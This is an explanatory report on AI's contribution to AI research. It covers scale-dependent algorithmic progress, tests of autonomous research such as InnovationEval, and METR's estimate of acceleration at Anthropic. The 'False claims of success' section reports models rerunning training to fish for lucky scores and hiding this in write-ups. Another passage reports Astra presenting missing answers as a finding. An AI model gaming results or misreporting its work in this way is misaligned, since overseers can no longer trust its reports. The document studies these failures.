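The largest difference was between the transformer and the LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. In runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also included published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data (threefold), better ways of splitting text into units (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word (twofold).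 The combined gain was about 60-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. They trained modern transformers, transformers with 2017-style components and LSTMs of various sizes on the same web text, and tuned the learning rates of all three with equal care. The runs used between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations, though the LSTMs stayed below 10<sup>17</sup>. The two kinds of transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate, and the LSTMs improved more slowly. At 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the modern transformer was 26 times as efficient as the LSTM.

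Between those two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the transformer's advantage rose 4.1-fold. If the advantage is a power of compute, C, the exponent is ln(26/6.3) / ln(30), or about 0.42:

gain ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>0.42</sup>

Every tenfold increase in compute then raises the gain about 2.6-fold, and at 10<sup>23</sup> operations the gain is about 14,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' own figure is 21,400-fold for a run of 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the size they took as the frontier in 2025. Their figure includes the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts.

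Two innovations account for 91% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of about 850. "Chinchilla rebalancing", named after a 2022 DeepMind model, contributed another factor of about 10. It corrected a rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, a mistake that wasted more compute as training runs grew. Everything else combined contributed a factor of only about 2.5.

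### How far the extrapolation goes

The two measurements are a factor of 30 apart, but the extrapolation from the larger one to 10<sup>23</sup> operations covers a factor of more than three million, so a small error in the exponent changes the result a lot. If the exponent were 25% lower, the gain at 10<sup>23</sup> would be about 3,000 instead of 14,000, and if it were 25% higher, about 65,000. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale to check.

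The extrapolation looks somewhat too high compared with other estimates at the scale of 2017. It puts the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold, compared with 60-fold in the 2024 study and 20- to 50-fold in another estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues have since reduced their estimate of the total gain up to 2023. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930-fold. A later version, which cites work from September 2026, puts it at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times larger than that total. Scale-dependent changes still account for 88% of the new total, so the revision changed the estimated size of the gain more than the finding that most of it depends on scale.

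### What stops when compute stops

An innovation like the transformer keeps adding to measured software progress for years after its discovery, as long as training runs keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow larger over time without any new invention. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

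If compute stayed fixed, this source of progress would stop. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman uses the paper's results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to transformers.

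Past rates of software progress therefore overstate what research alone achieved, and returns calculated from them are too high. The calculation based on OpenAI's staff and compute shows roughly how much this matters. Ho's guess of tenfold progress a year raised its result from 0.96 to 2.0. If half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger training runs, as in Tillman's example, the returns fall back to 1.0 and 0.33. The two corrections would almost cancel. But the one-half share comes from tiny models that had no post-training, so it could easily be wrong for frontier models.

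*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains the problem mathematically. The usual model multiplies software quality by training compute, so either can substitute for the other without limit. An appendix sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms improve capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms very quickly, but the company would have to wait for more chips to get most of the benefit. The appendix treats Gundlach and colleagues' experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual model. Ho is more cautious because the evidence comes from a single study and relies on a long extrapolation.

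Even with a fixed stock of chips, a company could make its largest training run several times bigger, given that OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024. But it could do this only once, and would have fewer chips left for experiments.

Scale dependence can also support the case for an explosion. A company that stopped adding chips today would still have far more compute than anyone had when the transformer appeared. Suppose its researchers found a design that was no better than today's at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but whose advantage grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM. In a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the new design would immediately be almost 50 times as efficient as today's, with no new chips. In a forum discussion of the study, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one reader argued similarly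 that if two changes produced 91% of past progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Another replied that the remaining improvements had been small, so software progress without more hardware would probably be disappointing.

Tillman thinks either conclusion is possible. Growing compute may make groups of previously useless algorithms useful, and nobody knows how many remain to be found at today's scale. Forecasts based on past progress could therefore be too high or too low. The study found only two such discoveries in more than a decade, though, which suggests they are rare.

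### Josephson's test of individual innovations

Six months before the Gundlach study, Epoch AI published a guest article by Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, that made a similar argument by examining individual innovations. Josephson's team called an innovation compute-independent if it helped about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helped little or not at all in small models but a lot in large ones. They classified innovations by looking at published results and at which models used them. Techniques that appeared only in the largest models were probably compute-dependent.

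*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the article, estimates the gain from each innovation. Results in the original transformer paper suggest a 20- to 50-fold gain over the best earlier translation systems. Mixture-of-experts gave a 7- to 11-fold gain, while two compute-independent innovations, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, gave about 1.7-fold each. Josephson concluded that compute-dependent innovations had produced perhaps 99% of the total gain. On a logarithmic scale, the preprint's figures put that share at a little under 90%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 91%.

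The team also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time. A gain below 1 in the table means that the technique made training less efficient:

| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
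| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three techniques were supposed to be compute-independent, meaning that they would help equally at every scale, and the last two compute-dependent. As expected, the last two did better in the larger model. But the combined gain from the first three fell by almost half. If that decline continued, they would help little in a frontier model.

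These tests are weak evidence about frontier training. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the team stopped training well before either was finished. They didn't test mixture-of-experts, and neither of the compute-dependent techniques beat the baseline. The gain figures for those two techniques also seem too low in the larger model, where both ended with a lower error than the baseline. By Sanderson and colleagues' own definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1.

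Josephson's article also discusses DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while Llama took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Software can evidently make up for a large shortage of hardware, but Josephson points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most, such as mixture-of-experts, work best in large models.

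Josephson went further, arguing that researchers need a lot of compute to discover such innovations as well as to use them. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answered that what a leading lab calls a small experiment may now use hundreds of top chips, enough to reveal effects that no small group could see.

The Gundlach results give Davidson some support on this point. The transformer was already six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, about one second of work for an H100 chip, and its faster improvement with scale was visible with at most 30 times as much compute. A lab that measured how its ideas scaled could have noticed the transformer's advantage using little compute. Chinchilla rebalancing would have been harder to notice because, according to Tillman, it made almost no difference below about 10<sup>20</sup>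 operations.

### Better data

The argument from scale is weaker if most software progress comes from better data, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge claims it does in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text heavily, generate synthetic examples and choose data to suit the tasks they care about. Ho thinks Millidge's argument is strongest for models trained on synthetic data or by distillation. But some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude such models, so Ho isn't convinced that data explains all of the progress.

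Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the question directly in September 2026. *pretraining progress is mostly data* combined seven published methods for building and training models with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations and scored them on fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

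This is also some of the best evidence on how fast software improves on fixed compute, because the old and new methods had the same compute budgets. Together, the two kinds of improvement raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which doubles it about every 18 months. At the threefold yearly rate from the 2024 study, efficiency doubles in less than eight months.

The experiment left out many of the gains at AI companies, including gains from synthetic data and from reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han think accounts for much of the progress since 2024. It also used only public methods, and some of the model improvements were designed for much larger runs. The true rate on fixed compute is therefore probably higher than 1.57.

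The gains from better data, by contrast, may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and so benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering could even harm a large model, which would run out of text and have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Tillman cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, some of the twelvefold gain would disappear in a frontier model.

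Better data could still help drive an explosion. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works. Reinforcement learning environments may offer less room for improvement. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that companies will already have spent tens of billions of dollars on them by the time AI can do the research, leaving fewer easy gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

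### Ho's conclusion

Ho's main evidence against a strict limit from training compute is that AI became considerably more capable in the year before the essay, while training compute grew little. Better data seems to explain this more easily than innovations that need larger training runs. AI systems doing research might also find many small improvements that work at any scale, or a few that work extremely well at today's scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them, but he can't rule out that much more capable AI systems would succeed.

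Ho weighed the faster rate of progress against its dependence on scale and considered a software explosion less likely than before, but still possible. Ho clarified in the comments that this judgement accounts for shortages of compute for experiments as well as for training. It leaves roughly a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude within a year. Ho would like someone to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with much more compute and to test better data and post-training in the same way. Gundlach had told Ho that the runs were small mainly because the team was short of compute.

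## Can AI carry out a research project alone? (October 2026)

Most of the calculations about returns and bottlenecks describe a company whose AI systems already do all of its research. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of how close AI was to that point. Two leading models each tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain. But by August, Anthropic had reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

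### The tasks in a researcher's job

In Epoch AI's March 2025 essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett argued that people overestimate how much of research is abstract reasoning, meaning work, including coding, that needs only language, logic or mathematics. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, such as writing articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important.

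They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether each required only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. They concluded that to fully replace a researcher, AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, keep long projects on track and handle physical experiments. AI that could do all this could also do most routine jobs, so they expected those jobs to be automated before research.

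But medical science is a poor model for AI research. Many of the tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought needed more than reasoning involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, which AI researchers don't handle. The rest of their argument, about software, colleagues and long projects, still applies to an AI company.

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they correctly expected coding to be automated first. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that some research staff at the leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI. The best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days,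 up from seconds in 2023.

AI has therefore taken on work in AI research faster than Erdil and Barnett's argument suggested. But their argument was about replacing researchers entirely, which can only be tested on a whole project.

### InnovationEval

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test called InnovationEval, which measures whether an AI can discover something comparable to the result of a recent paper it has never seen. They chose a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and interpret experiments, and decide when to stop.

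Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one chip. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the paper. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Owen and Bye compared any improvement with SDPO's. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of SDPO's gain.

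Sol did achieve 35%, on a generous assessment. But its method seems to have copied earlier techniques that Sol had access to, and it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Other leading models came out before Epoch AI finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would have discovered the method. It instead tested whether they could carry it out, and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

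| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustments |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below the original |

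These models couldn't fully reproduce a result even when they knew how the method worked, so coming up with ideas is evidently not the only obstacle. The researchers interviewed in 2024 had expected engineering to be the easier part.

### False claims of success

Both Sol and Fable 5 reported inflated results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better because some runs score higher by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

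The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

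An AI company could tolerate a high failure rate if it could recognise the successes. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. With 1% of them, it could complete about 140 projects of this size a day. Even if only one in 100 succeeded, the company would have more than one new method a day.

But if the other 99 also claimed success, finding the one that worked would take either researchers' time or more training runs. The extra runs would use up experiment compute, which sceptics expect to be scarce.

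### What one paper can show

InnovationEval shows that these two models can't reliably match a good human paper, though they might sometimes do so. If each had a one-in-four chance of matching SDPO, the chance that both would fail would still be more than half.

SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it is a published success, and many research projects fail. Most human teams might also have fallen short of it with 3,000 GPU-hours, so the 15% figure doesn't compare AI with a typical researcher. And a test based on one post-training method is weak evidence about other kinds of AI research, such as designing a new architecture or improving data.

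Owen and Bye think recent models scored far better on the test than models from a year earlier would have. They plan to expand and repeat the test, and each repetition will need a paper too new to be in the models' training data. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, shows no newer InnovationEval results for November 2026.

A similar test avoided memorisation by using unpublished papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the research questions from two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design and were bad at abandoning approaches that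 weren't working. They also managed their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways.

AI does better when someone else has defined the problem and success is easy to measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train NanoGPT, the small model that Trammell suggested for experiments on parallel research. The human record was 2,600 steps, down from a baseline of 3,290. Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, did much better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

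The strongest results in AI's favour come from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design experiments and learn from them. On each of its eight open-ended problems, the model decides what to try and a separate AI agent writes the code, with a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much.

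This matters to the dispute about fixed chips because better experiments can partly substitute for more experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives compute a weight of two thirds, making every experiment 2.3 times as informative would raise research input by about 74%. Across the interval, the increase ranges from 10% to 170%.

This ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the compute that models save, but only about every 15 months when measured by their final scores. TasteVal doesn't test choosing the problem, writing the code or deciding whether the finished result is worth anything, so the models may be better than experts at planning the next experiment and still fail at a whole project.

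### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho, proposes a way to track which parts of AI R&D can be done by AI. The existing O\*NET entry for computer scientists is too vague for this because it lists tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. The three researchers listed more than 60 tasks at a leading AI company and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, running things, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the service to customers reliable.

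They rated each task by how much they thought current AI automates it:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
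| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Researchers could use the list to track the share of tasks AI has automated, to ask staff how much AI helps with each one, or to see which parts of the job a benchmark covers. The ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates. Some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos for each other. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

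### Partial automation and whole projects

Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which corresponds roughly to a rating of 4. InnovationEval requires a rating close to 5 on every task in a project. The two results are compatible because people can still choose the goals, correct mistakes and reject bad work in the 26%.

Without those corrections, small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 10 steps without an error only 35% of the time, and 20 steps 12% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, but the agents in these tests often carried on with bad results or presented them as good ones.

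Epoch AI found the same pattern when it gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. However, Fable 5.1 was good enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

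Newer models haven't changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees.

In July, OpenAI said that Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, autonomously, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (IT之家, 2026). This is closer to routine research work than to invention, because Luna's training could rely on methods that already worked. InnovationEval required the same model to come up with a better method.

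If AI took over 26% of the work and the staff spent the time they saved on the rest, the company could still do about 35% more research. As in the models of the whole economy, most of the effect would come from automating the last tasks. AI also makes people faster at the tasks they keep. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people speeding up a training script with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. Neither figure measures the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic estimated separately in November.

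The automated share of work at Anthropic doubled almost once a month between March and August. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate. The figure also depends on how the company defines and counts its work. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no dramatic acceleration in published discoveries of optimisations by August, though laboratories may be keeping their own secret.

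Forecasts suggest AI could do the remaining work within a few years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In early 2026, Ho tested AI on his own job for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. He gave even odds that AI could rebuild the interactive website of a complex economic model on its first try by late 2027, and even odds that it could analyse data and write a publishable article about the results by around the end of 2028.

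## The speed-up measured at Anthropic (November 2026)

InnovationEval tests what AI can do without people, but AI companies mostly use AI and people together. In November 2026, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is a large effect for AI that can't yet do research alone. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing the whole time, and the Epoch AI researchers' doubts are about what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

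### What METR measured

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

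The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
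| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the higher figure could still be right for Anthropic.

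Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

Epoch AI's public index offers less evidence about this so far. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, and one record can't show that the rate has changed, because a jump can easily look like an acceleration when there are few data points. Epoch AI's statistical test for acceleration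 compares a constant trend with several alternatives, including separate trends for reasoning models and other models, a single change of pace, and continuous acceleration.

All these figures describe well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models.

### What readers can't check

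METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed when progress first accelerated in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI was showing "signs of life" in doing important work on its own. But without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, which is consistent with Epoch AI's tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

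Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two kinds of evidence most needed in the debate about a software explosion. Even the people who saw this material could not settle everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

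Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The two organisations' estimates are not independent, because they used much the same internal data, but METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

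### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose growing training compute and better software each used to contribute half of all progress. If progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's figures and uses a range of two to three times.

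If labour and experiment compute matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour multiple needed may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

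Self-reports like these are weak evidence. METR's pilot on the training script assigned people to AI models at random, but it compared only two models on a single task.

### Tadepalli's reply

Three weeks after the assessment came out, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR had given AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may also have greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments. Tadepalli used a Cobb-Douglas formula from Greenblatt:

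software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. With no extra compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46. But the researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, so more compute is worth buying. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

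Tadepalli applied this split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. AI then accounts for 44% of the whole speed-up, research compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%. If the speed-up was exactly twofold and these shares are logarithmic, AI without extra research compute would have made progress about 1.36 times as fast, instead of the 1.74 times that METR's 80% implies.

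Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. But METR said it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli explains this by saying that Anthropic can buy or reassign more compute.

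The summary also gives Tadepalli's answers to three objections:

- **Extra compute may be expensive.** A company that wants more chips for research may have to take them from training or from customers. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled.
- **Anthropic may have been slow to adjust.** AI would get 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best possible increase. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading lab paid so little attention to how it uses its chips.
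- **Labour may matter more than the formula assumes.** A weight of about 90% on labour would rescue METR's figure, but AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

The last answer could be taken further. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, AI's share would be only about 27%.

The weakest step is the assumption that research compute rose in proportion to AI's help. Increasing compute that much would be Anthropic's best choice if chips had a constant price and each additional bit of progress were worth as much to the company as the last. If Anthropic had a fixed research budget, its best choice under the same formula would be to buy no extra compute, because AI makes its staff and its chips more valuable in the same proportion.

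Anthropic could also test the assumption against the growth of its research compute. That compute was already growing before the speed-up, so only growth above the old trend can explain faster progress. If it would otherwise have grown fourfold in a year and AI doubled researchers' productivity, the assumption implies that it grew about eightfold. No published figures show whether it did.

It is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff say. Greenblatt's formula implies that 12 times the labour alone would make software progress almost four times as fast, already more than Cotra's estimate. If research compute had also risen 12-fold above its trend, progress would be 12 times as fast, which nobody has reported. Either AI helps much less than the staff believe, or research compute did not grow in proportion to labour.

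Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, it seems reasonable to credit AI with the result. But a software explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, and Anthropic could not then have bought the extra compute, so Tadepalli's narrower way of counting is the relevant one.

The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's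 Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed their early warning threshold. If Tadepalli is right about the shares, the requirement about the cause is harder to meet.

### Why a doubling fits both sides

METR's estimate would not show whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion, even if everyone agreed on it. The pace of software progress can double under both optimistic and pessimistic formulas, and their predictions differ much more for larger speed-ups. The table shows how much research labour each pace would require on fixed compute, with labour and pace both measured relative to their levels before automation. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

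| Pace of software progress | Greenblatt's formula | CES with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times the labour | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 3 times | 7.4 times | 22 times |
| 4 times | 12 times | 117 times |
| 5 times | 19 times | 1,700 times |
| 6 times | 26 times | Impossible |

The right-hand column uses the formula that Davidson reconstructed from Erdil and Barnett's argument, and that formula caps the pace at about six times today's. In July, a METR researcher guessed in a note (METR, 2026) that overall research progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, as in Greenblatt's formula. But nobody can measure productivity well enough to tell 3.5 from 5.2.

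If software is improving three times as fast, as Cotra's calculation allows, the two formulas already differ more. That speed-up takes about seven times the labour under Greenblatt's formula and 22 times under the CES formula. The staff's figure of 12 falls between them but is too rough to favour either.

A better test would follow the same company for longer. In Greenblatt's formula, each doubling of labour makes progress 46% faster. In the CES formula, a doubling adds 24% when progress is at twice its old pace and 15% when it is at three times. If AI labour keeps doubling while research compute stays on its old trend, the two formulas should be easy to tell apart within a few doublings. Software progress at seven or eight times the old pace, without unusual growth in research compute, would rule out the CES formula with these settings. If progress levelled off at three or four times the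 old pace while AI labour kept multiplying, the sceptics would have good evidence for a bottleneck.

Such a test needs separate figures for research labour, research compute and software progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. With a few years of both kinds of data, outsiders could at least check Tadepalli's prediction.

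### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company can speed up for a while without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. As AI takes over more tasks, research labour can grow much faster than software efficiency. Once AI does all the tasks, that source of growth ends, and with a fixed number of chips, the number of AI researchers doubles only when efficiency doubles.

In Greenblatt's formula, that is enough if the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If *r* is 0.96, as estimated from OpenAI's staff and compute, labour would have to rise about 3.7-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant, so progress would slow down. If *r* is 1.89, as estimated from research papers, labour would have to rise 1.95-fold, and progress would accelerate very slightly.

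*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July by Cunningham and others, also distinguishes a temporary speed-up from one that sustains itself. Nobody has yet measured the paper's threshold for a loop that includes the wider economy. METR's public figures don't supply it because they show how fast progress has been, but not how much each improvement adds to the next.

Cotra still extrapolated from METR's result. If the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

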